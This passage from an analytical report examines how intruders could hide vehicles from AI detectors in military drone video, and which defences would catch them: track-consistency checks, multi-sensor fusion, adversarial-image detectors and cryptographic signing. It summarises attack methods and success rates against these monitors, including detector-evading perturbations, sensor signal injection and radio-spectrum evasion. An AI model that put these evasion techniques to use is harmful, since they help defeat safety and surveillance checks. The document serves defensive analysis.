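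Keeping a perturbation small is most useful when people look at the picture but aren't looking for the truck. A technician might be checking that the video is clear, or a crew might be concentrating on one building. In the 2019 raid in Syria, only Maven detected the nearby vehicle. A perturbation that made Maven miss it would have left it undetected, whereas obvious distortion across the picture would have drawn attention.

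Random checks are more dangerous to the intruder. Although people in the RAND scenario review only what the AI detects, Zhang and colleagues expected that defenders would sometimes discover an attack through spot checks, and they called the time this takes "highly variable". Suppose that analysts open 1 percent of all clips at random and that the truck appears in n clips. The chance that they open at least one of those clips is

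1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63 percent for 100 clips and 95 percent for 300. An analyst who opens the clip will probably still see the truck if the image was slightly perturbed, but probably won't if it was edited well.

This weakens the argument that small changes suit long operations, because a supply route that trucks use every week will appear in hundreds of clips. One missed truck wouldn't prove tampering, but repeated misses on the same road might lead someone to investigate. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people watch for such patterns of failure. They estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks and defenders could then distribute it within hours.

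### Checks on how objects look and move

A program can also check the model's output for contradictions. Tracking software links an object's boxes across frames into a track. PercepGuard, a defence built by Man and colleagues, uses a small neural network to estimate what kind of object it is from the position, height and width of each box in the track. If the detector has labelled the object a person but it moves like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It can decide from five frames, about a sixth of a second of ordinary video.

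The team digitally added patches to driving videos to make the detector label a car as a person. The patches stood in for patterns that an attacker could project or show on a screen. PercepGuard caught more than 99 percent of the attacks when the attacker didn't know about it, with false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary tracks. An attacker who knew about it could also change the shape of the boxes, and detection fell to 86 percent for the largest patterns. The team then gave PercepGuard the car's own speed and its speed relative to the other object, and tested it in a driving simulator against attackers who knew about the check.

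| What the attacker controlled | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and laser scanner | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| All three | 73% |

Controlling a second data source therefore helped the attacker much more when that source was the speed sensor. Man and colleagues didn't bound the pixel changes, and they considered norm-bounded attacks too weak a test for PercepGuard. They also left out attackers who alter the data digitally. As in the argument from replacement, they reasoned that someone with that access to a car could change the system's decisions directly.

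PercepGuard would miss a truck hidden by either a small perturbation or a good edit, because it checks the track of each reported object, and a truck that the detector never reports has no track. When Muller and colleagues tested PercepGuard against an attack that suppressed all tracking, it detected none of the cases, since the output looked like that of an empty road.

Their own defence, VOGUES, does look for the hidden object. A separate model searches the picture for parts, such as a vehicle's wheels or a person's limbs, and VOGUES tries to match each set of parts to a tracked object. It raises an alarm if the model finds wheels but the detector reports no vehicle. VOGUES detected 99.5 percent of digital attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles when the attacks were not designed with VOGUES in mind. The results were the same for every type of attack, which suggests that perturbations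 aimed at the detector hardly affected the search for parts. VOGUES raised false alarms on about 3 percent of ordinary samples.

VOGUES is close to the opposite of a monitor that would give an attacker reason to prefer small changes over a replaced picture. Its second model can still find a truck's wheels when a perturbation hides the truck, but not when an edit removes the whole truck. Muller and colleagues designed VOGUES to imitate human perception, and they acknowledge that it can't detect a false object that looks real to people.

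An attacker who knows about VOGUES can try to fool both models together. With no limit on the pixel changes, a digital attack can always succeed, but in the team's tests the average change was 127 grey levels per pixel and the altered pictures looked plainly wrong. The paper is inconsistent about how much stronger such an attack must be than an ordinary one, giving 30 times in the abstract and about 50 percent in the main text. Whichever is right, 127 levels is far outside any customary norm bound.

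Xie and colleagues later tested both defences against their patterned umbrella, which makes a drone misjudge its distance from the person it is following. They optimised a new pattern to keep the false boxes consistent from frame to frame, and for VOGUES the apparent limbs as well.

| | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not given | 66% |
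| First attack pattern | 61% | 89% |
| Pattern designed to pass the check | 3% | 52% |

The new pattern almost eliminated PercepGuard's alarms, and VOGUES raised fewer alarms for it than for an ordinary umbrella. The VOGUES result is less certain because Xie's team had to rebuild part of the system and adapt it to follow a single person. The pattern was large and conspicuous. The attacker succeeded by making the false output plausible, which did not require small pixel changes.

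### Checks against the drone's own movement

When a drone steers by its camera, defenders can also check its other sensors, because a false picture changes how the drone flies and those sensors record the change. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) investigated whether an intruder could get past this check by falsifying the camera images and the flight sensor readings together.

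They simulated a four-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera. The drone followed a ground vehicle in one task and landed on it in the other, locating the vehicle by a square marker both times. It also used satellite navigation and motion sensors to track its own position. The team added two monitors. The first, called a chi-squared detector, predicts the next sensor readings from the drone's earlier movement and the commands it has received, then raises an alarm if the real readings differ by much more than normal noise would explain. The second is a neural network that learns what normal sequences of readings look like.

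The simulated attacker starts with a very small error in the drone's apparent roll (sideways tilt) and lets the resulting drift grow only as fast as a real drone could move. The attacker then removes the effect of that movement from the sensor readings and shifts the marker in the image to match. The controller receives readings and images consistent with a drone flying correctly, while the real drone drifts away.

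The drone drifted up to 3 metres in the tracking task and 1 metre in the landing task, by which point the vehicle had left the camera's view. Both monitors raised alarms at about 1 percent of time steps, the same rate as without an attack. When the attacker began with an error ten times as large, the alarm rate rose to between 26 and 79 percent, depending on the task and the monitor. A smaller starting error was less likely to be detected but took longer to push the drone off course.

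Changing only the images worked much worse. Once the drone had drifted 0.4 metres, the monitors raised alarms 42 to 79 percent of the time, because the flight sensors still reported its true movement.

The attacker's stealth here depended on the drone's motion, not on the size of the pixel changes. Khazraei and colleagues made each false image by moving and resizing the whole vehicle on a stored background, which changes many pixels by large amounts. A perturbation of 8 grey levels that pushed the drone equally far off course would presumably set off the same alarms, provided the flight sensors had not been tampered with. The evidence comes from ten simulated runs per task, in which the attacker had an accurate model of how the drone flies.

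This result applies to drones that steer by the picture. A surveillance drone whose video goes to a truck detector flies the same route whether or not the detector finds a truck, so its flight sensors record nothing unusual. Flight data could still expose a replay, because if the aircraft turns left while the ground in the video moves as though it were flying straight, the footage can't be current. A small perturbation leaves the motion of the ground intact, and so does an edit that removes only the truck. Flight data therefore gives an attacker a reason to choose a small perturbation over a replay, but not over a good edit.

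### How far can an alarm rate rise?

Khazraei and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, for every possible monitor, the alarm rate under attack exceeds the rate in normal use by no more than a chosen margin. Tests with two monitors can't establish this for all monitors, but a standard result in information theory can.

Let P(x) be the probability that the monitor receives data x under attack, and Q(x) the probability that it receives the same data in normal use. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

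D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it is large if the attack often produces data that would be rare in normal use. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit that holds for every monitor working from that data:

alarm rate under attack − normal alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02 for one frame, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. A monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could then flag at most 11 percent of altered frames, whatever its design.

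Time works against the intruder, because the divergences of independent frames add up.

| Independent frames | Total D | Most the alarm rate can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.00 |

After 100 frames the limit is 1, so the inequality no longer rules out any level of detection. A real monitor may still perform far below that limit and miss the attack, because it applies the wrong test or never combines the frames. Neighbouring video frames are also very similar, so collecting 100 independent frames would take much longer than the 3.3 seconds that 100 ordinary frames last.

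D can be large even when a perturbation stays within a norm bound. Suppose a camera's random noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, and a monitor knows a pixel's true brightness. Shifting that pixel by 8 levels moves it four standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, which is 8 for this one pixel. In practice, the monitor doesn't know the true scene, and the variety of roads, roofs and trees hides the shift.

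By contrast, a recording of the same road on another quiet night may differ from the current picture by far more than 8 levels at many pixels and still have a D close to zero, because it resembles the pictures the monitor normally receives. A statistical monitor would have little evidence of the replacement until the intruder repeated the recording or something happened that the feed should have shown.

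A universal perturbation is easier to detect across many frames because the pattern stays the same while the scene changes. Suppose the brightness at one position varies between unrelated frames with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Averaging 400 such frames cuts that variation to 50/√400, or 2.5 levels, so a fixed pattern of 8 levels would begin to stand out. An intruder could avoid this by changing the pattern often, but would lose some of the convenience of preparing a single pattern in advance.

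### Other sensors

Readings from a second sensor can contradict a false picture, however the intruder made it. Zhang and colleagues imagined a system that combines optical cameras, radar images and intercepted radio signals. A printed pattern on a vehicle might fool the camera's model, but the radar would still detect metal and the radio receiver would pick up transmissions. They recommended combining sensors as one of the main defences against adversarial attacks.

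Their case for it assumes that the attacker can't inject data digitally. An intruder who can alter only the camera feed faces the same difficulty as someone with a printed pattern, because the radar data is still correct. An intruder who gets in where the feeds are combined might be able to alter all of them and make them agree, as Khazraei's attacker did with the images and flight sensors.

Zhang and colleagues also warned that combining sensors badly can be disastrous. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. According to the US accident investigators' report, which the RAND team used, the camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the impact. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of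 her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. At times it classified her as "other", which it treated as stationary.

The RAND team concluded that a majority vote would have failed because two of the three sensor systems had not identified her correctly. They recommended that a combined system keep a continuing record of each object and match new detections to it even when the label changes. Uber later made this kind of change to its software.

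The voting rule matters just as much when an intruder has blinded one sensor. Suppose three independent sensors each detect a truck 70 percent of the time and give a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Truck found, no attack | Truck found, one sensor blinded | False alarms, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 78% | 49% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor detects it | 97% | 91% | 14% |

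Under the majority rule, blinding the camera hides the truck about half the time. If any one detection is enough to raise an alarm, blinding the camera does little to hide the truck, but the operators get about twenty times as many false alarms.

When radar detects a truck that the camera's model has missed, someone may check the picture. If the picture was only slightly perturbed, that person sees the truck and probably blames the model. If it was replaced with one of an empty road, they have to explain why the radar and the camera disagree. They might suspect the video, or they might distrust the radar and leave the truck undetected. A replacement is therefore more likely than a small change to expose the intruder, but less likely to reveal the truck.

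Small errors can sometimes get past a system that combines sensors. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, simulated malware in the camera feed of a self-driving car running Baidu's Apollo software, which also used a laser scanner. The malware made almost invisible changes to the pixels, which led the software to misjudge where a vehicle or pedestrian was going. In scenarios where a crash was possible, the malware caused crashes in 53 percent of 568 runs. Attacks with random targets and timing caused no crashes in 131 runs.

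The attacks by Jha and colleagues are the best evidence here that an intruder can combine small pixel changes with stealth, but the stealth came mainly from keeping each attack short and keeping the resulting errors within the range that the detector makes on its own. The quickest attacks needed only 14 camera frames, or about a second. An intruder who wanted to hide a truck for an hour couldn't rely on a one-second error, and a system that combined the camera with a working radar would have far longer to detect the disagreement.

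### Detectors of altered images

Many researchers have built programs that test each picture for signs of an adversarial change. A common method is to examine the numbers that the target model computes between its input and its answer, since a perturbed picture often produces unusual values there. Developers designed these programs to catch small changes, so an intruder who relies on such changes should worry about them. There is no particular reason to expect the programs to flag genuine footage from another day.

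They do well against the attacks their developers trained them on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses models that match pictures with words, and its detectors reliably separated altered from unaltered pictures for five kinds of attack. A real intruder, however, may know about the detector and plan for it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts such an attack as a success only if it fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold. The attacker then looks for the change δ, within the norm bound, that maximises

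L(x + δ, y) − λS(x + δ)

where L is the classifier's loss, S is the detector's suspicion score and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm.

Detectors have a poor record against attacks aimed directly at them. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that such attacks can often bypass detectors that had appeared reliable. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), they got past a detector 99.8 percent of the time. Training the detector on attacks of that kind reduced the figure to 53.8 percent.

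Large changes can also escape detection. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) altered pictures so heavily that people saw only noise, while the classifier kept its original answer with almost complete confidence. The study then tested detectors that measure how far a picture's internal values lie from normal ones. An attacker who knew which detector was in use and could compute its gradient could evade any of them. Evidently, the size of the pixel change did not determine whether these detectors worked.

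An intruder who attacks the detector needs its parameters as well as the target model's. But the detector can also burden the defender with false alarms. Developers often set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of unaltered pictures trigger it, which would mean 90 false alarms a minute on video at 30 frames per second. A usable system would need a much stricter threshold or would have to combine many frames, and published tests on small still pictures don't show how well it would then perform.

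*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that flags repeated, similar pictures, which an outsider might send to a model while searching for a change that works. An adaptive attack got past it only by adding a lot of noise. An intruder with a copy of the model could search on that copy instead, so the monitor would never receive the test pictures.

Detectors of AI-generated images seem to give an intruder a better reason to use small perturbations, because editing a truck out with an image generator may leave traces that they recognise, but these detectors are also easy to fool. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven of them with full knowledge of each and found that they generally lacked resistance. Attacks made for one detector often worked on others of similar design, and among those built on the image model CLIP, the success rate never fell below 77.6 percent.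 *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* found the same weakness in detectors that rebuild a picture with a neural network and measure the error. Its attacks worked even when the defender used a different network than the attacker, although they may not work on other types of detector.

An intruder could therefore edit the truck out of the picture that people and models receive, then add a small perturbation that would only need to hide the edit from the detector.

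## Are there reasons other than stealth to keep a change small?

There are a few reasons, but most of them lead an attacker to limit something other than how far each pixel value moves. An attacker may be unable to make a large change, or may want to save effort, keep the rest of the feed correct, or make the model's error look like an ordinary fault. Attackers have a reason besides stealth to limit the norm of a change mainly in radio attacks, where a larger change takes more power to transmit.

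### Disturbing a sensor from outside

An attacker without write access to a feed may still be able to disturb the sensor with light, sound or radio energy. The argument from replacement doesn't apply directly to this attacker, who may have no way to substitute another picture. Disturbing the sensor also gets around the feed's digital protections. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that interference can enter the sensor's analogue circuits, before any integrity check on the data. A camera that signs its video would then sign the disturbed picture too.

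In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) did this with light by aiming a projector at a camera from the side. Some of the light bounced between the lens elements and landed elsewhere on the sensor as a "ghost", like the coloured spots in photographs taken towards the sun. This ghost carried the projector's picture. The team used it to create a traffic sign on a blank background, or placed it over a real sign so that a classifier would label it as a different one. The ghost could hold less detail as the projector moved further away.

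| Distance | Detail in the ghost | Sign created | Sign altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 blocks | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

These results are for an attacker who knows only the camera. An attacker who also had the classifier's parameters could compute the best pattern for the few blocks available, and succeeded up to 100 percent of the time in the laboratory. Outdoors at four metres, this stronger attack changed how signs were classified 51 percent of the time at dusk, 43 percent at night and never at noon, when sunlight overwhelmed the projector's light.

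The changes were coarse and large. For the best results, the projector had to deliver about 4/3 as much light to the camera as the surroundings did. In the team's model, the camera's automatic exposure would then dim the rest of the scene to 3/7 of its brightness, so a pixel at 120 grey levels would fall to about 51. That drop of about 69 levels is more than eight times the customary limit of 8, and it occurs even in parts of the picture that the ghost doesn't cover. Man, Li and Gerdes didn't restrict the pattern to small changes, reasoning that people don't usually look at these pictures. They still tried to minimise its size, mainly because it represented "attack power and cost".

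Radio interference offers finer control over some sensors. In a charge-coupled device (CCD), the pixels' charges pass one after another through a single measuring circuit, so a well-timed radio signal can alter a single pixel. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) describes an attack on a camera that read 36 million pixels a second, which meant changing the signal every 28 billionths of a second. The attacker could not see the camera's output and so did not know when each frame began. The injected picture was displaced, its colours were wrong, and the signal could only brighten pixels. An ordinary small perturbation also has to darken many pixels and put each change in the right place.

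*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) overcame several of these limits and used the extra control to make large changes. It added whole pictures, in grey or colour, to the output of 15 CCD cameras, and could darken pixels as well as brighten them. The maximum brightening ranged from 41 to 156 grey levels across the cameras. With the antenna 7 centimetres away, it inserted cars and people into 60 dark scenes, and three object detectors found at least 96 percent of them.

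Most cameras now use another type of sensor, CMOS, and neither team reproduced its effect on one. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) instead attacked the connection between the sensor and the camera's processor. On the camera they studied most closely, the processor discards any row of pixels that arrives corrupted. Rows with blue and green filters alternate with rows with green and red ones, so when a row is lost, the processor misreads the colours of the rows below it. This produces a bright stripe across the picture. A single stripe hid, created or altered objects in up to 98.5 percent of cases, with the attack launched from at most 30 centimetres away.

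The attacker in that experiment could choose the number, position and width of the stripes, but had little control over the pixel values inside them. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates this kind of interference and limits the shape of the change by fixing the number of stripes to match what the transmitter can produce.

Sound can move a drone's camera. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel out shaking. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound at a frequency that made the gyroscope register false movement, and the gimbal turned the camera to correct for it. Tracking software is designed for objects that move smoothly between frames, so the sudden turn could make it follow the wrong person. The attack succeeded in 95.5 percent of trials on a commercial drone. The camera can move only as far and as fast as the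 gimbal can turn, but even a slight turn changes the pixels along every sharp edge by large amounts.

Too much power can spoil an attack. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, note that it can damage the circuit, and Ren's team found that it could overexpose the picture or cause communication errors. These are reasons other than stealth to limit power, but they apply only to changes far larger than a few grey levels.

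Zhang, Yang and colleagues also show how a monitor could impose a much tighter limit. Many sensors have shielded pixels that never receive light, so their values should reflect only noise. Interference raises those values too. If it adds δ to a shielded pixel and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of getting through r rows without an alarm is

N(θ − δ)ʳ

where N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. If each row has a 99 percent chance of staying below the threshold, the attacker gets through 100 rows 37 percent of the time and 500 rows less than 1 percent of the time. A weaker signal improves those odds, so this attacker does have a reason to keep δ small, but the reason is stealth.

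### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

Some defences find drones by detecting their radio transmissions. They turn the received signals into a spectrogram, an image of the power received at each frequency over time, and an object detector draws a box around each drone's signal. An attacker flying a drone by radio can't remove its signal without losing contact, but can transmit a second signal over it.

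*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* limited the average power of that second signal to a tenth of the drone's own. This is strictly a norm bound, because average power is the mean of the waveform's squared values. But the bound applies to the radio wave, not the spectrogram's pixels. Amplitude scales with the square root of power, so the added signal could have about 32 percent of the drone's amplitude, while 8 grey levels is only 3 percent of the brightness scale. The spectrogram is also logarithmic, so even a weak signal can change the pixels a lot at a quiet frequency.

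The researchers trained one waveform to hide a DJI Mavic 2 Zoom but leave three other types of drone detectable. They then transmitted it over the air, with all the drones three metres from the receiving antenna.

| Detector | Target drone's signals missed | Other drones' signals missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 71.5% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv11 | 99.9% | 5.1% |
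| Faster R-CNN | 90.3% | 6.9% |

The attacker had substitute models of all five detector designs but not the parameters of the detectors under attack. The target drone stayed on one channel, which made it easier to hide than a drone that changes frequency. Results for other drones varied more. In tests on recorded signals, two of the five detectors scored 0.90 and 0.92 out of 1 for finding a Mavic Pro despite waveforms made to hide it.

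Stealth seems to be the main reason the researchers stopped at a tenth of the drone's transmit power. Raising the power in tests on recordings made the target harder to detect and left the other drones as easy to detect as before. They describe the limit as a balance between hiding the drone and "low detectability". Saving energy would hardly justify it, because if the drone transmits at 100 milliwatts, the limit allows 10, and even the full 100 would be tiny next to what the motors use. A better practical reason is that a strong signal might jam the attacker's own link to the drone.

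Earlier work on radio attacks gives similar reasons. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) treats a perturbation as nearly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the background noise, a limit meant only for stealth. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) sets a power budget to make the attack "stealthy (i.e., hard to detect) and energy efficient".

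Power is a more serious constraint for an attacker far from the receiver. In open air, a transmitter twice as far away needs four times the power to deliver the same signal, so a distant attacker may only be able to make a small change. This is the best reason other than stealth for a norm bound. It doesn't apply to an intruder inside a computer network, who needs no more power to change a pixel by 200 levels than by 8.

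### Saving effort

A universal perturbation takes very little computation to apply. Adding one to 1080p colour video at 30 frames per second takes about 187 million additions a second, which a cheap processor can manage, whereas live editing needs a graphics card. The waveform in the radio attack lasted about half a millisecond, and the transmitter repeated it.

This advantage is independent of stealth, and it could matter for malware running on a drone's computer with little spare capacity. An intruder using a universal perturbation also doesn't have to find the truck in each frame, as they would to paint over it.

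But preparing the pattern in advance saves the same amount of computation whether the pattern is small or large. Adding 80 to a pixel takes the same work as adding 8. A larger pattern would probably be more reliable too, as the TNO tests on military vehicles suggest. An intruder who cared only about effort would therefore use a strong precomputed pattern, or replay old frames, which takes almost no computation.

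### Keeping the rest of the feed correct

An intruder may want to falsify one detail while the victim still receives accurate information about everything else. Suppose two armed groups are fighting a common enemy, and one has broken into the other's drone feed. The intruder might want its partner to keep finding the enemy's tanks but miss the intruder's trucks. An intruder who also watches the feed for intelligence would have a similar reason not to ruin it.

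In published experiments, attacks are usually selective because that makes them harder to notice. Ren and colleagues left the real background in place partly to avoid abrupt changes that might alert the victim. The 2018 attack on video classifiers kept other actions correctly labelled for much the same reason.

An intruder who wants to hide only certain objects, for reasons other than stealth, has a reason to limit which pixels change but not how much they change. A truck 60 pixels long and 30 wide covers 1,800 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a 1080p frame, so an intruder could paint it out completely and leave more than 99.9 percent of the picture untouched. The universal perturbation in the TNO tests altered the whole picture and made every kind of vehicle disappear, which a selective intruder would want to avoid.

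The radio attack shows that a weak signal can be selective if the attacker trains it to be. This may have been easier than hiding one type of truck, though, because the target stayed on a fixed channel while the other drones chose theirs independently, and two trucks on the same road aren't separated in this way.

### Passing for an ordinary failure

A victim may blame the model for an error that an intruder caused. If nobody investigates as a result, the benefit is stealth. Deniability is a separate benefit only when the victim knows that something went wrong with the picture but can't show that anyone caused it.

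Large changes can be deniable as well, because a deniable attack has to look like a familiar fault, and many familiar faults are large. The coloured stripes that Jiang and colleagues produced look like harmless glitches that owners of Raspberry Pi computers, Google Pixel phones and iPhones had already reported. Man, Li and Gerdes expect any detector of malicious ghosts to raise false alarms, because natural ghosts are so common. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) also warns that shadows, fog, rain and lens flare often resemble adversarial changes.

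A small perturbation may be harder to pass off as an accident once someone finds it. Investigators with an untouched copy of the frame could subtract it from the altered one to recover the pattern, then test it. A pattern that blinds one particular model but, like the TNO pattern, loses most of its effect when its values are shuffled is very unlikely to be accidental.

A stripe leaves more room for doubt, although the shielded pixels could help settle it. At its best reported setting, the detector from Zhang, Yang and colleagues misses 2.7 percent of attacks and raises false alarms at the same rate. Checking every frame of ordinary video would then produce about 49 false alarms a minute. One alarm would therefore prove little, but a long run of them would be hard to dismiss. If investigators find malware on the video server, keeping the pixel changes small no longer helps anyone deny the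 attack.

An attacker might keep a change small to make an army stop trusting its detector. Analysts would have to see the truck that the model missed, in a picture that looks genuine even once they know the model failed. Editing the truck out would hide the failure, and analysts could blame visible distortion for it. A small perturbation suits this aim well, but it works only while the analysts don't suspect tampering, so it still depends on stealth.

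## Which defences deal with an altered feed?

Authentication is the main defence because it lets a receiver check that a frame came from the right camera and that nobody has changed it since, even slightly. It can't expose changes that an intruder makes before the camera signs the frame or after the receiver checks it. Defenders may therefore also want models that are harder to fool, but training such models usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

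### Encryption and authentication do different jobs

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Without the key, an outsider can't copy the readable feed and train a substitute model on it. But encryption doesn't necessarily show that someone has changed the data.

One common encryption method combines each bit of the video with a bit from a secret stream, which the receiver removes. If an intruder flips a bit in transit, the same bit is flipped in the decrypted video, and the decryption still appears to work. In uncompressed video, flipping the bit worth 8 changes a pixel value of 120 to 112, but a value of 112 to 120. Without the key, an intruder who doesn't already know the picture can't tell which will happen, and so can't aim a perturbation. They could still damage the video without the receiver knowing why.

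Stored video has a similar weakness. In *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, a paper from the recorder manufacturer Ampex on military video, Weir (2026) points out that anyone with the key to an encrypted archive can do whatever they like with the files. Encryption keeps outsiders away from the recordings but doesn't prove that they are genuine.

### How a receiver checks a frame

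A camera can prove a frame's origin with a digital signature, which uses two mathematically related keys. The private key stays inside the camera, and anyone may have the public key. The check has four steps:

1. The camera compresses the frame into a string of bytes, F.
2. It computes a hash of F, a short value that depends on every bit. With the SHA-384 method, the hash is always 48 bytes long.
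3. It combines the hash with the private key to make a signature, then sends both the frame and the signature.
4. The receiver hashes the frame that arrives, F′, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If it doesn't, the receiver rejects the frame.

A message authentication code (MAC) does the same job with one secret key, K, which the camera and the receiver share. The camera sends the code t = MAC(K, F) with the frame, and the receiver accepts F′ only if

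MAC(K, F′) = t

Suppose an intruder brightens one pixel of an uncompressed frame from 120 to 121. In binary, 01111000 becomes 01111001, a change of one bit in about 50 million, yet roughly half of the hash's 384 bits change. Roughly half also change if the intruder replaces the whole frame with a picture of an empty road. The check fails in both cases and does not show how large the change was.

The argument from replacement included a penalty, C(δ), that might be lower for small changes. A working signature makes the penalty the same for any change, however slight, so an intruder has no reason to keep the change small.

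Short authentication codes can be enough to protect a live link. Lumistar's *secure uav telemetry systems*, a vendor's guide, describes the signing option in MAVLink 2, a common format for drone commands and flight data. Signing adds 13 bytes to each packet, including a 48-bit code made with a shared key. There are about 281 trillion possible codes, so an intruder sending a thousand guesses a second would need almost 9,000 years to try them all. MAVLink doesn't protect the video, which normally travels separately.

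A message authentication code (MAC) is quick to compute, but anyone who can check it can also forge it. If a drone shares its key with a ground station, an intruder who controls the station can alter a frame and compute a new, valid code. If the drone signs its frames instead, the station needs only the public key to check them, so the intruder could not sign an altered frame. Signatures therefore suit feeds with many recipients.

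### Old frames and lost packets

A signature alone doesn't stop replay, because yesterday's frame still has a valid signature today. This would give an intruder a reason to replay old footage instead of adding a small perturbation. To prevent replay, the camera has to sign each frame's time or position in the sequence along with the picture, and a receiver of live video has to reject frames that are too old.

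Weir suggests including each signed block's start and end positions, and overlapping two sets of blocks so that nobody can insert footage between them. He would put the signatures in the video's existing metadata channel, where ordinary players can ignore them.

Signing takes much more computation than hashing, so a camera might sign once a second rather than once a frame. The receiver then can't confirm the first frame of each block until a second later, which is too long a delay for an FPV pilot but not for an analyst.

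Lost packets cause trouble as well. A stream of 4 megabits per second sends about 380 packets of typical size each second. If the link randomly loses one packet in a thousand, the chance that a whole second arrives intact is

0.999³⁸⁰ ≈ 0.68

About a third of the one-second blocks would then fail the check even without an intruder, unless the drone resent the missing packets. Users who see that many failures will probably start to ignore them. A MAC on every packet avoids this, since a lost packet doesn't affect the others. A drone could use MACs on the radio link and add signatures for the archive.

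### Where signatures stop working

The protection covers only part of the frame's path. The table is based on the assumption that the camera signs each frame immediately after compressing it.

| Where the intruder acts | Does the signature expose the change? |
|---|---|
| Sensor, using light or radio interference | No |
| Camera software, before signing | No |
| Digital link, ground station or archive | Yes, if the receiver checks |
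| Detector's input, after the check | No |
| Detector's output | No |

The gap between the signature check and the detector's input matters most for small perturbations, because they are easiest to deliver there. The signature covers the compressed data, but software has to decompress and resize the frame before the model can use it. An intruder who controls that software can change the pixels after the signature check. The same intruder could also tamper with the checking program so that it accepts everything.

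Defenders could narrow this gap with an audit, keeping the signed originals and running a random sample of them through the same model on a separate, clean computer. If the clean computer finds a truck that the working system missed, someone has probably interfered. Unlike an analyst's spot check of the altered picture, this audit would work equally well against a small perturbation, a good edit and a deleted detection.

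Anyone who steals the private key can sign any picture, and it will pass the signature check. The risk is greater for drones than for office computers because the enemy can recover a crashed drone and take it apart. If each drone has its own key, a stolen key compromises only that drone's video, and the owner can tell receivers to stop accepting that key.

An analogue link has no bits to hash, so the cheap drones in Ukraine that broadcast analogue video can't use any of this without switching to digital equipment.

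Routine re-encoding can also break a video's signature. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a guide from a standards body for security cameras, explains that a signature remains valid only while the encoded video is unchanged. A military network may compress video again for users with slow connections, which breaks the camera's signature even though nobody has tampered with the scene. The server that compresses the video could sign the new version, but users would then have to trust that server, and an intruder who controlled it could get altered video signed.

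Some systems try to handle re-encoding with a fingerprint, a summary of the picture that still matches after ordinary processing. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, recommends using fingerprints and hidden watermarks to recover provenance records that have become separated from a file. A fingerprint that tolerates compression must tolerate changes of a few grey levels, so it would probably still match a slightly perturbed frame but not a picture of a different road. An operator who treated a match as proof that nobody had altered the frame would give an intruder a reason to keep the change small. Painting out a distant truck might also leave the fingerprint matching, because it changes so little of the picture.

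### Signed video in 2026

Armed forces already share video standards, but there appears to be no public figure for how many of their cameras sign their video. The board that sets US and NATO motion-imagery standards lists integrity among its aims, according to NGA. The main NATO format is STANAG 4609. The Czech defence standards office adopted its fifth edition as a national standard in *Digitální zobrazování pohybu* (2023).

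ImpleoTV's *UAS LDS Packet example* states that every metadata packet in a drone's video must carry a timestamp and a checksum, a number that the receiver recomputes to detect transmission errors. The checksum uses no secret key, so an intruder who changes the packet can calculate a new checksum to match.

Weir argues that signed hashes would fit easily into STANAG 4609 video. The proposal comes from a company that sells recorders, and it doesn't show that armed forces use signed hashes. A paper from TRMC, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges, lists encryption and security labelling for motion imagery among the subjects that still need investigation.

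Civilian standards are more developed. Most cameras that sign their images follow C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies for recording a picture's origin and editing history.

| Product or standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 phone | Supports C2PA |
| Sony PXW-Z300 video camera | Supports C2PA |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | Signing system for news organisations, from May 2026 |
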